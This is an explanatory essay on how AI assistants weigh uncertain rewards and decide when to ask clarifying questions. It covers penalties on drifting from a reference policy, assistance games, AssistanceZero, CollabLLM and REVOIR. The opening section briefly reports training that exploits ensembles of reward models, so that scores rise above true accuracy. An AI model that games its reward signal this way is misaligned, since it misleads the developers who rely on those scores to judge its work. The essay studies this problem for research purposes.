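In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a cautious start can make later training go worse. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter assistant on a fixed set of comparisons, each with a different penalty for moving away from its starting policy. They then continued training each version against the mean score of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage, which adds up how far the reward score exceeded true accuracy, was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

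The result concerns staying close to a reference policy, not cautious rules for combining scores, and the evidence for it is weak. It comes from three settings and one family of models. The second stage also used a stronger penalty for versions that had a penalty in the first stage, so the effects of the two stages weren't separated. The damage measure divides each quantity by its starting value, and in one run the gap reached −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero.

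The proposed explanation is that a strong penalty makes the assistant's answers less varied, so later training has fewer ways to improve them and exploits the reward models instead. But the measured variety was almost the same in all three versions, and the result of the proof in the paper's appendix is the opposite, that variety increases with the penalty. The finding is a reason to test what happens when training continues after a cautious first stage, but not yet a reason to expect harm.

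### The case against caution

If the posterior is right and the scores measure what the user gains, caution lowers the user's average gain. In the opening example, choosing the second edit gives up half a point on average. Over a hundred such choices with independent errors, the first edit would total 100 points on average and the second 50, and the first would have the lower total less than 1% of the time.

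A loss of 3 may hurt the user more than a gain of 3 helps, but if so, the scores should reflect that. Ranking responses by the entropic rule is the same as maximising the expected value of −exp(−r/β), so it is an expected-utility rule for a user whose losses hurt more and more as they grow. If r already accounts for this, applying the rule counts the same harm twice.

Caution also systematically favours the familiar. A new way of presenting a report may be excellent, but reward models trained on conventional reports will probably give it conflicting scores. An assistant that always avoids options with conflicting scores will never offer it, and users who would have loved it won't know that they missed it. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about a self-driving car that considers only rare disasters and so never merges onto a busy highway.

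### The case for caution

The main reply is that the posterior is least reliable where optimisation pushes the policy. A correct posterior mean discounts poorly supported scores, but an ordinary ensemble's mean does not, and a variance penalty can substitute for the missing discount. In the earlier example, a familiar response scores 2 with an error variance of 1, and a strange one scores 3 with an error variance of 4. Any penalty weight λ above 1/3 ranks the familiar response first, as the correct posterior means do.

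On this view, caution is a crude correction for a bad estimate, and the assistant can remain neutral to risk. For example, if a strange response scores −3, the right discount would raise the estimate to −0.6, but the variance penalty lowers it below −3. This rarely matters, because a search for high scores wouldn't have picked that response. The penalty also helps only when the models disagree about the responses they overrate, so it doesn't correct errors they all share.

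The argument about a hundred choices also has a gap, because it assumed independent errors, but one assistant serves many users with the same reward models. If the two models that score this kind of edit negatively are right, they are right every time, and the total is −300 instead of the 200 it would be if the other models were right. The average is still 100, so expected utility still favours the first edit if points really add up across users. But the good and bad results no longer cancel out, so the developer is making one large bet.

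Some losses are also permanent. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the robot can carry on, because the worst it is likely to do is much less serious. An assistant faces both kinds of case. A clumsy paragraph wastes a minute of the user's time, but overwriting the only copy of the report may destroy weeks of work.

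If the reward models gave the overwritten file a low enough score, the assistant could go on maximising the mean, but they learn such scores badly because comparisons measure large gaps poorly. Caution can compensate if at least one model gives the disaster a low score. If none does, the developer has to add the missing penalty directly, for instance by subtracting reward for any action the assistant can't undo. That penalty can be large for deleting files and zero for rewording a sentence, so it needn't make the assistant cautious about everything outside the reward models' training data.

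## Why must expected utility include what the person says next?

So far the assistant has had to finish the edit in one message. If the user can reply, the assistant can also ask a question, such as "A light trim, or one page?", but it needs a way to value that question. Asking leaves the report unedited and lowers the user's utility by 1 point, so a rater who judged the question as finished work would give it −1. Any benefit comes from the edit that follows the answer. A message's expected utility is therefore the average utility of the conversations it could lead to, weighted by how likely each one is.

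### Working through one question

Suppose users answer this question correctly nine times in ten and otherwise name the wrong edit, perhaps because they misread it. Each combination of preference and reply then has this probability:

| | Replies "a trim" | Replies "one page" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a light trim (0.6) | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Wants a one-page summary (0.4) | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.42 |

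If the user replies "a trim", the probability that they want one rises from 0.6 to 0.54/0.58, or 0.93. The light trim is then worth 9.3, which beats the 7 from the moderate cut. If they reply "one page", the summary is worth 8.6. The average over both replies, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.58 × 9.3 + 0.42 × 8.6 = 9. Subtracting 1 for the question leaves 8, which is more than the 7 from an immediate moderate cut, so the assistant should ask.

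The same calculation works for longer conversations. Let b be the assistant's current belief, meaning its posterior over θ given the transcript so far. Let P(u | m, θ) be the reply model's probability that a person with preferences θ answers message m with u. (In general it also depends on the earlier transcript.) A message that ends the conversation is worth Σ_θ b(θ) · U(m, θ), as before. A message that invites a reply is worth

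Q(b, m) = −c(m) + Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_u P(u | m, θ) · V(b_u).

Here c(m) is the burden message m places on the user, and b_u is the belief after reply u, with b_u(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u | m, θ). The term V(b_u) is the value of the best next message under that belief. Choosing that message requires applying the same formula again, and so on until the conversation ends.

An assistant can estimate this value by simulation. It draws a θ from its belief, draws a reply that a person with that θ might give, updates its belief on the reply, and chooses its next message under the new belief. When the simulated conversation ends, it scores the outcome with the θ it drew at the start. It then averages the scores over many runs.

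The simulated assistant must choose its messages without access to the drawn θ. Otherwise it would make the right edit whatever the person replied, and asking any question, even one about the weather, would seem to be worth 9.

### Where the mean-reward argument fails

The proof that averaging over reward models amounts to acting on their mean required each response to have the same probability for every θ. In a conversation, the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's messages and the user's replies. The probabilities of the messages still don't depend on θ, but those of the replies do. For example, a user who wants a summary replies "one page" nine times as often as a user who wants a trim.

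An assistant could miscalculate the value of asking in two ways. It might predict the replies correctly but still score edits by its initial mean rewards of 6, 4 and 7. The moderate cut then looks best whatever the user answers, so asking is worth 7 − 1 = 6. Or it might keep both reward models but draw replies independently of θ, for example by predicting "a trim" 58% of the time for every user. A reply would then be no evidence about θ, so the belief would stay at 0.6 and 0.4 and asking would again be worth 6. In both cases the assistant never asks, because making the moderate cut immediately is worth 7.

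Both assistants have the right average rewards, and the second also has the right overall frequency of each reply, but neither accounts for the correlation between replies and rewards. The size of the error is easiest to see when an assistant plans to do whatever the user answers. That plan is worth 8, but it seems to be worth only 4.2 if replies are simulated independently of rewards, because simulated users who want a summary then ask for a trim 58% of the time.

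The first mistake is a common shortcut in reinforcement learning. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) compares full Bayesian planning with planning in the "mean MDP", a single model of the task built from average rewards and average transition probabilities. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of making decisions in steps.) The equations are the same except that the mean-MDP planner doesn't update its belief inside the plan, though it does update when real evidence arrives. An assistant that planned this way would respond correctly if a user volunteered "one page, please", but it would never ask for instructions, and a test of how well it follows them wouldn't reveal this.

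Sorg and colleagues keep the shortcut, since full planning is intractable, and add a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus grows with the standard deviation of an action's reward across the posterior, and with how much the candidate models disagree about what will happen next. The cautious rules in the previous section subtract a penalty for much the same quantity. Sorg and colleagues add a bonus instead because their agent sees the reward for each action, so trying something uncertain helps it choose better later. In the editing example, a bonus for uncertain reward would favour the light trim over the moderate cut, which is a mistake if the edit ends the conversation. The bonus for disagreement about what happens next would encourage asking, because the two kinds of user answer differently.

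An agent that plans with a fixed mean reward can still choose to gather information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent facing two doors, one hiding gold with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a reward of −100. Listening reduces the agent's reward by 1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. Ignoring discounting, an agent that opens a door at random gets −45 on average, and one that listens first gets 9. In the paper's general problem, the agent learns its reward function from an expert's demonstrations and receives no further evidence about it while acting. It can therefore fix the mean reward and still plan to listen, because what it hears is evidence about the doors, not about how bad tigers are. Fixing the mean reward fails only when the agent's observations will be evidence about the reward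 function, as a user's replies nearly always are.

### One score for a whole transcript

A single scoring function can still work if it scores whole transcripts. Write τ for a transcript and P_π(τ | θ) for its probability when a person with preferences θ talks to an assistant with policy π. The joint probability of θ and τ can be split in either order, as p(θ) · P_π(τ | θ) or as P_π(τ) · p(θ | τ). So

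Σ_θ p(θ) Σ_τ P_π(τ | θ) · r_θ(τ)
= Σ_τ P_π(τ) · [Σ_θ p(θ | τ) · r_θ(τ)]
= Σ_τ P_π(τ) · E[r_θ(τ) | τ].

The expression in square brackets is again a mean reward, but it is weighted by the posterior after everything the user has said in that transcript. These weights don't depend on the policy, because the probabilities of the assistant's own messages are the same for every θ and cancel in Bayes' rule. Developers can therefore choose the scoring function before they search for a good policy.

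In the editing example, the transcripts that begin with the question get these scores:

| Reply | Edit | Score from the starting mean | E[r_θ \| transcript] |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a trim" | Light trim | 5 | 8.3 |
| "a trim" | One-page summary | 3 | −0.3 |
| "one page" | Light trim | 5 | 0.4 |
| "one page" | One-page summary | 3 | 7.6 |
| Either | Moderate cut | 6 | 6 |

With the scores in the last column, the best policy is to ask and then obey, which averages 8. With the scores in the third column, no edit made after asking can score more than 6.

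The assistant still has to predict the replies correctly to use these scores. P_π(τ) averages over θ, so a user's first answer should change the prediction of their second. The scores also depend on the reply model. If users answered at random, the score for the summary after "one page" should be only 3.

A reward model's scores for transcripts depend on who rates them. Suppose users rate their own finished conversations on a shared scale, and developers fit a model to the ratings by least squares. With enough data, the fitted score for a transcript approaches the average rating from users who have that conversation, which is E[r_θ | τ]. If outside raters judged the edit by their own taste, the score would approach the starting mean instead, because 60% of them would want a trim whatever the user had written. Comparisons are less suitable than ratings because scores fitted to them needn't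 follow the mean reward, as in the Pell Grant example.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the general form of the assistance games mentioned earlier, in which only the human knows θ. The human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, r_θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and observes the human's actions. It needs no separate reward for learning, because it can't earn much of the shared reward without finding out what the human wants.

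In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If every θ is equally likely, 90 of one kind is worth 45 on average and 50 of each is worth 50, so a robot that hasn't seen the human's choice should make 50 of each. But suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. After the robot sees two staples, its mean for θ is 1/6, so it expects 90 staples to be worth 75. Averaged over the human's three possible choices, the robot's output is worth about 67, compared with 50 if it hadn't seen the choice.

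Once the human has acted, the robot receives no more evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended Ramachandran and Amir's result to this last phase of the game, proving that the robot's best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean θ. The theorem doesn't apply before the human acts.

The human can do better still by making the first move more informative. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are then worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who considered only their own turn would make two staples. If the robot then made 90 staples, they would be worth 45.9. In the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains about 4 from the robot's response. People who understand how an assistant will interpret them may therefore phrase their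 replies to inform it, and an assistant whose reply model ignores this will misread them.

### From a game to a planning problem

A game with two players who know different things is usually very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. The hidden part is θ, and the observations are the human's actions. They also proved that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

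In this reduction, one planner chooses both the robot's action and a rule telling the human what to do for each θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the resulting plan is optimal only if the human always picks the best action. An assistant can't choose how its users behave, so researchers more often fix a model of human behavior and look for the assistant's best response. This again gives a POMDP, which the recursion at the start of this section solves for a conversation.

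The fixed model doesn't have to describe a rational person. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) let users follow any rule that depends on their goal and the current state. They tested assistants based on this model in two game-like environments and in a program that guesses which folder a user is looking for, and users needed substantially less effort in all three. However, some simple models are distorted by the number of ways to word a request. If a model gives every equally good action the same probability, ten ways to ask for a trim and one way to ask for a summary make requests for trims ten times too likely. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) avoids a similar distortion in a block-moving task by treating equivalent actions as one.

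Even with a fixed model, exact planning is hard. If the assistant considers ten messages at each turn and the user might give ten replies to each, five exchanges produce ten billion possible conversations. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect no efficient general method for it. Their proof uses an unusual case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use that information. In a restricted version, where the assistant can only offer harmless help that users accept whenever it suits them, a rule that doesn't look ahead does nearly as well as possible. Questions don't fit that version, because answering them takes effort even when it doesn't help.

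Planning for later evidence also matters when the assistant can't ask questions. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the assistant learns nothing about the reward function until a set time and then learns it completely. The best policy balances expected reward against the ability to pursue many possible rewards later. An editor in that position should save the original report, since it can still shorten it once the user explains what they want, but can't restore deleted text. An assistant that planned with a fixed mean reward would have no reason to keep a copy.

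Theoretical problems remain open. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and must learn how to communicate by observing each other. Its algorithms efficiently find near-optimal policies for both without a central planner. The human rarely has to change strategy, while the assistant adapts quickly, which makes sense if people dislike relearning how to communicate with their software.

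### Dialogue systems that tracked beliefs

Engineers were building systems on this principle before large language models existed. The main problem was recognising the user's speech. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reports that speech recognisers still got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many public places and cars. A conventional phone system followed a flow chart based on its best guess at what the caller had said, so a single error could send it down the wrong branch.

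The POMDP systems instead kept a belief over the caller's goal, the caller's last utterance and the history of the call. A *user model*, which is a kind of reply model, gave the probability of each utterance given the goal and the system's last message. A separate model gave the probability of what the recogniser heard given what the caller said. The system chose its next message using the whole belief rather than just the most likely goal. If it misheard "north" as "south" once, the caller could repeat the word, and each repetition shifted the belief back a little, so the system needed no special procedure for correcting errors.

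Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reports that early work on toy dialogue systems confirmed the benefits of this approach. But even a moderately sized system could have more than ten billion each of possible states, actions and observations, so developers needed approximations. One was to group goals that the conversation hadn't yet distinguished, treat them as equally probable, and split the group only when the caller mentioned something that separated them. Another was to train on simulated callers, because too few real ones were willing to help. Both ideas reappear in current work with language models.

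### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled assistance games from fewer than 20 possible goals to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without being shown the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. The two don't talk, so the "replies" are the blocks the person places and breaks.

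Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the algorithm that Coste and colleagues used for language models, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the reward was too noisy. Early guesses about the house were usually wrong, many rewards came from the person's actions, and the assistant had to learn both what the goal was and how to act on it from the same signal.

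AssistanceZero separates these tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network has four outputs, or *heads*, which all use the history so far:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates future reward.
- The reward head gives a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house, which is the belief about θ.
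- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

During the search, the program picks an action for the assistant and draws a human action from the fourth head. It adds both to the history, gets a new belief from the reward head, and averages the reward over that belief. The update has to come before the scoring because the human-action head already averages over θ, so scoring the person's simulated action with the old belief would treat it as independent of what they want. The update restores the connection, just as E[r_θ | τ] does for a transcript. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the old belief is fine for the assistant's own action, which reveals nothing about θ, and that using it there makes the estimates less noisy.

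They tested assistants on 1,000 episodes with unseen houses and a simulated builder trained to imitate people:

| Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search at test time didn't hurt performance (80.2% of the goal with 158 human actions), so by the end of training the policy head had learned what the search found.

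After a practice round, sixteen people then each built a house once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero 3.1, an expert human 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate an expert 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero sometimes removed others like it.

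These results show that planning with a belief over a huge set of goals is feasible when the goals have a regular structure. They are weaker evidence that this approach beats RLHF. The researchers didn't test RLHF because comparing single moves, such as a step to the left, makes little sense in this game. The assistant also couldn't ask questions and learned only from what people did anyway, so the experiment leaves out the choice between asking and acting.

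### Rating a question by its outcome

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could apply to chat assistants. The messages would be the actions, and a written task description would be θ. One language model would simulate the user, and another would evaluate the outcome. Other researchers have trained language models in similar ways, but without an explicit belief or a search.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) start from the same problem as Lang and colleagues, that raters who see only the next message can't judge a clarifying question. These raters may prefer a complete answer that assumes one meaning, even though it could describe the wrong sport to someone who asks about the rules of "football".

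Their alternative is to judge the question after one more exchange. For each ambiguous query, they simulate k users, each with a different correct answer in mind. User i replies to the question, the assistant answers ŷᵢ, and the question's score is the share of users for whom ŷᵢ matches the answer they wanted, yᵢ. This is the recursion cut off after one reply, with all k values of θ equally likely. The same θ is used to simulate the reply and to score the answer, so the average is taken over θ and the reply jointly. To keep θ from leaking to the assistant in tests, they count a user's reply as a failure if it contains the wanted answer.

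They trained three language models to ask better questions and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the final answers cover the ones users wanted:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Ask, trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Ask, trained on simulated next turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead may not explain all of the gain in the last row, because the single-turn reward model was a general one trained on ordinary chat, whereas the new method used the correct answers for this task. Another version also simulated the next turn but scored a question by how probable it made the correct answers. It did better than the single-turn reward model with Llama 3 and Gemma, but slightly worse with Llama 2 (27.2 against 28.3). So looking ahead helped most when the final score directly measured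 what the user wanted.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) looks further ahead and covers more kinds of task. It defines the *multiturn-aware reward* of a message as the expected score of the whole conversation, given the user's goal. To estimate this reward, a language model is given the goal and simulates the user for a few more turns. The final score combines success at the goal with a judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. The paper's formula does not condition the probability of future turns on the goal, but the simulator needs the goal because the simulated user's replies would otherwise carry no information about it.

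The assistant being trained sees only the conversation. Across many training tasks, the same opening request comes with different goals, and the assistant learns to send the message that does best on average across those goals. It learns to act on something like a posterior over goals without computing one. The prior is the mix of goals the developers put in the training set.

In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One response makes several assumptions and writes the code, while the other asks about the details. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A task-completion test gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question.

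The best-performing kind of training on this reward raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on hard maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised it to only 12.5%. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. But it also answered clear questions directly less often (72%, down from 90%), so part of what it learned was to ask more in general.

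A study tested whether the gains hold for real users by having 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, though some participants complained that it made them repeat information. Everyone had to exchange at least eight turns, which may have favoured an assistant that asks questions, so the results are weaker evidence about short requests. The study is still better evidence than any score from a simulated user because real people were answering.

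An assistant can also do this calculation during a conversation, without special training. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a language model write several guesses at what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, the program draws a guess, simulates the answer of a user with that intent, updates the weights and finds the best action under them. This is the recursion from the start of this section, with plain-language descriptions in place of θ. Exact planning is intractable, so the program plans as if it will act after one answer. It therefore undervalues questions whose answers would mainly show what to ask next.

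## When is a question worth more than an answer?

In the editing example, a reply that is right nine times in ten raises the expected value of the edit from 7 to 9. Those 2 points are the question's *value of information*, the expected gain from choosing after an answer arrives instead of before.

With b and b_u again standing for the assistant's belief before and after reply u, and EU(a | b) for the expected utility of edit a under belief b, the value of information of a question m is

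VoI(m) = Σ_u P(u) · max_a EU(a | b_u) − max_a EU(a | b).

In the first term the assistant can pick a different edit after each reply, while in the second it has to pick one edit before seeing the reply.

### Why a free question can't hurt on average

If asking carries no penalty and the assistant's model of the user is correct, the value of information is never negative. Suppose the assistant asks but makes the moderate cut whatever the user says. It gets 7 on average, the same as if it hadn't asked. It would switch to another edit only if the reply made that edit worth more, so switching can only raise the average.

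In general, for any edit a₀,

Σ_u P(u) · max_a EU(a | b_u) ≥ Σ_u P(u) · EU(a₀ | b_u) = EU(a₀ | b).

The inequality holds because the best edit after each reply is at least as good as a₀. The equality holds because the possible later beliefs, weighted by the probability of each reply, average to the current belief. This follows because P(u) · b_u(θ) equals b(θ) · P(u | θ), and P(u | θ) sums to 1 over the replies. Taking a₀ to be the best edit under b completes the proof. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) uses the same argument to show that the expected reproductive value of information is never negative.

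A particular reply can still do harm. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) defines the value of data as the reduction in loss from acting on it. This value depends on the true θ, and a decision maker can only estimate it beforehand. In the editing example, following a correct reply raises the value of the edit from 7 to 10, and following a wrong one lowers it to 0. If replies are right with probability q, the expected gain from following them is 3q − 7(1 − q), which is 2 points when q = 0.9.

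The guarantee fails if the reply model is wrong. An assistant that believes replies are 90% reliable will follow them. If they are only 60% reliable, its edits are worth 6 on average, so asking leaves the user one point worse off than the moderate cut would, even with no penalty for asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who restate the proof for language-model assistants, also require that asking doesn't change which actions are available or what each one is worth. A question that makes the user miss a deadline violates that condition.

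They also consider an assistant that can choose only among a few drafts. Suppose scores span a range of width D, and each draft independently comes within ε of the best possible answer with probability at least 1 − δ. The best of K drafts then falls short of it by at most ε + (D − ε)δ^K on average. With D = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, this limit is 3.35 for one draft and 0.52 for five. If asking carries no penalty, a question worth 2 points in theory is therefore sure to help an assistant that writes five drafts, but might not help one that writes a single draft.

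### How reliable does the reply have to be?

Following a reply of reliability q is worth 10q, since the user gets the right edit with probability q and a worthless one otherwise. Asking at a cost of 1 therefore beats the moderate cut only if 10q − 1 is more than 7, which means q must exceed 0.8. At exactly 0.8 the two options tie:

| Reply | Probability of reply | Wants a trim | Wants a summary | Best edit | Value |
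|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a trim" | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.14 | Light trim | 8.6 |
| "one page" | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.73 | One-page summary | 7.3 |

The average value is 8, and subtracting the cost of the question leaves 7.

When replies are less reliable, the assistant should not follow some of them. At a reliability of q = 0.7, the reply "one page" raises the probability that the user wants a summary to only 0.61, so the moderate cut is still best. A trim is still best after the reply "a trim", so the question is worth 0.42 points before subtracting any penalty for asking. If q is below about 0.61, the question is worth nothing because the moderate cut is best after either reply.

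At the other extreme, a perfectly reliable reply is worth 3 points. *Value of Information* (2017), which covers the design of medical research, notes that no new data can be worth more than perfect information. Asking which edit the user wants is therefore not worthwhile if it loses more than 3 points, however well the assistant words the question.

A useless reply does less damage than a wrong one. Suppose 80% of users answer correctly and 20% write "whatever you think". The assistant learns nothing from the second group and makes the moderate cut for them, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 − 1 = 8.4. If those users named the wrong edit instead, asking would be worth only 7.

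The value of a question also depends on what the assistant could do without asking. If the moderate cut were unavailable, the best immediate edit would be the trim, worth 6, and replies would need to be only 70% reliable for asking to be worthwhile. If every edit mattered ten times as much and asking still took away 1 point, 63% would be enough. The assistant starts out 60% sure that the user wants a trim in all these cases, so if it asked whenever its confidence fell below some threshold, it would treat them alike.

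Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise confidence thresholds because developers have to tune them for each task. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires from the user, in settings from casual games to medical diagnosis. This removes the threshold, but effort and task success still have to be measured on a common scale.

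An answer is worth more if the assistant can use it again. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) analyses the case where someone faces a second decision and the utilities of the two add up. The values of the information for each decision then add up too, and since the second can't be negative, the total can't fall. If the user has three reports to shorten in the same way, an 80% reliable answer is worth 3 points in total, and the assistant has to ask only once.

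### Learning a lot without changing the decision

Many methods choose questions by how much the assistant expects to learn from the reply. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ), which is 0 bits when the assistant is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. A question's *information gain* is the expected fall in entropy when the reply arrives. In the editing example, the entropy starts at 0.97 bits, and a 90% reliable reply lowers it by 0.51 bits on average.

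Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the user prefers British or American spelling, and the two are equally likely. A reliable answer would provide one bit of information, nearly twice as much, so an assistant that maximised information gain would ask about spelling first. But if the report contains no words that the two spell differently, the answer can't change the edit, and its value of information is zero.

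Information gain is the value of information for one particular task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show this by replacing the task's reward with the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the user's true intent. The expected reward is then the negative of the entropy, so the gain from asking equals the information gain. This reward suits an assistant whose job is to report what it believes about the user, but an editing assistant's beliefs matter only if they affect the edit.

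An answer can show that the outcome will be worse than expected and still not be useful. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet maker planning a blend of ingredients. At today's true price of glucose syrup, the best possible profit is $2,800 instead of $3,250, but the best blend is the same, so the planner loses nothing by not asking. If the planner already knows every other fact, only learning the price of maltose changes the blend.

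Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that can take four steps through a grid to collect food, and can ask a person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Both routes that might be best include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. Their method finds the two candidate plans whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question that would reveal the most about that difference.

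This ties questions to decisions, but it can overlook compromises. The method generates candidate plans by sampling reward functions from the posterior and finding the best plan for each. In the editing example, that would produce only the trim and the summary, because the moderate cut isn't best for either kind of user. It also has no rule for stopping when the next answer would help too little to justify the question, so it might keep asking when the moderate cut would do.

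### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), the program described at the end of the previous section, in September 2026. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which was made in 1947 and remade several times. A language model writes up to five interpretations and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation, and the program divides each rating by the total to get a weight. The model then proposes five questions and simulates one reply to each question for each interpretation, such as "the 1994 one".

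After each simulated reply, the model drafts an answer under the new weights and scores it against every interpretation. The program averages these scores, subtracts a penalty for the messages, and asks the best question only if the result is higher than the value of answering now.

The program uses ratings because the probability a language model gives to a text also depends on irrelevant features such as typos and length. But ratings are a rough substitute for Bayes' rule. The model's instructions define 5 as neutral, so if the user's reply strongly confirms one interpretation (rated 10) and is neutral about the other four (rated 5 each), the confirmed one gets a weight of only one third.

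The question-answering experiments penalize long messages. The penalty is zero up to a threshold, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, then rises steadily and reaches 1 at twice the threshold. An answer's reward also lies between 0 and 1, so a message of that length can cancel out the benefit of a perfect answer. This formula accounts for the effort of reading a long question but not the irritation of answering many short ones, which carry no penalty.

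### Letting the user correct mistakes

If the user can correct a poor answer, acting also provides information. Suppose the assistant makes the light trim at once, and a user who wanted a summary says so, accepts a new edit worth 10, and loses k points for having to correct the assistant. Only 40% of users have to do this, so acting first is worth 10 − 0.4k on average. Asking first, with perfectly reliable replies, is worth 9. The assistant should therefore act first if a correction loses the user less than 2.5 points, even if that is more than twice the loss from a question. But this works only if the user notices the mistake and the assistant can undo it.

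REVOIR accounts for a possible correction by adding the expected value of a second attempt to the value of acting now. To save computation, it estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight given to any interpretation of what the user means, so the estimate is low when one interpretation is very likely.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with one language model simulating the user and another scoring the answers from 0 to 1. They compared it with a version that maximises information gain and with ReAct, a common prompt that has the model write a line of reasoning before each action. These are the averages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the largest word budget for the first two methods:

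| Method | Questions when the answer is final | Questions when the user can correct it | Corrections | Score when final | Score when correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

REVOIR asked half as many questions when corrections became possible. Its combined number of questions and corrections also fell at every word budget except the smallest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The other two methods asked about as many questions as before or slightly more, and also received corrections.

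With this small model, the scores are too close to favour any method, so the main benefit is that users have less to do. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.49, and a model that saw the correct answer and reworded it scored 0.62, so no method had much room to improve. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also scored higher than ReAct when the answer was final.

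The simulated user made corrections more readily than people would have. It rejected 18 of the 89 answers that human annotators also judged, but the annotators would have accepted 10 of those 18. Real users might therefore accept a reasonable first answer more often.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Giving a model more time to think may not help it work out when to ask. Researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked very few questions above the "low" level. The extra reasoning didn't reliably improve its answers either. They suggest that the model spent the additional effort on writing a better answer to its first interpretation rather than on considering whether it had understood the question.

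Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, apparently because they covered several interpretations. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors in four versions of the film. Such a list serves the same purpose as the moderate cut and makes a clarifying question less valuable. However, the scoring rules didn't penalise length, so the scores didn't reflect the effort of finding the right actor in the list.

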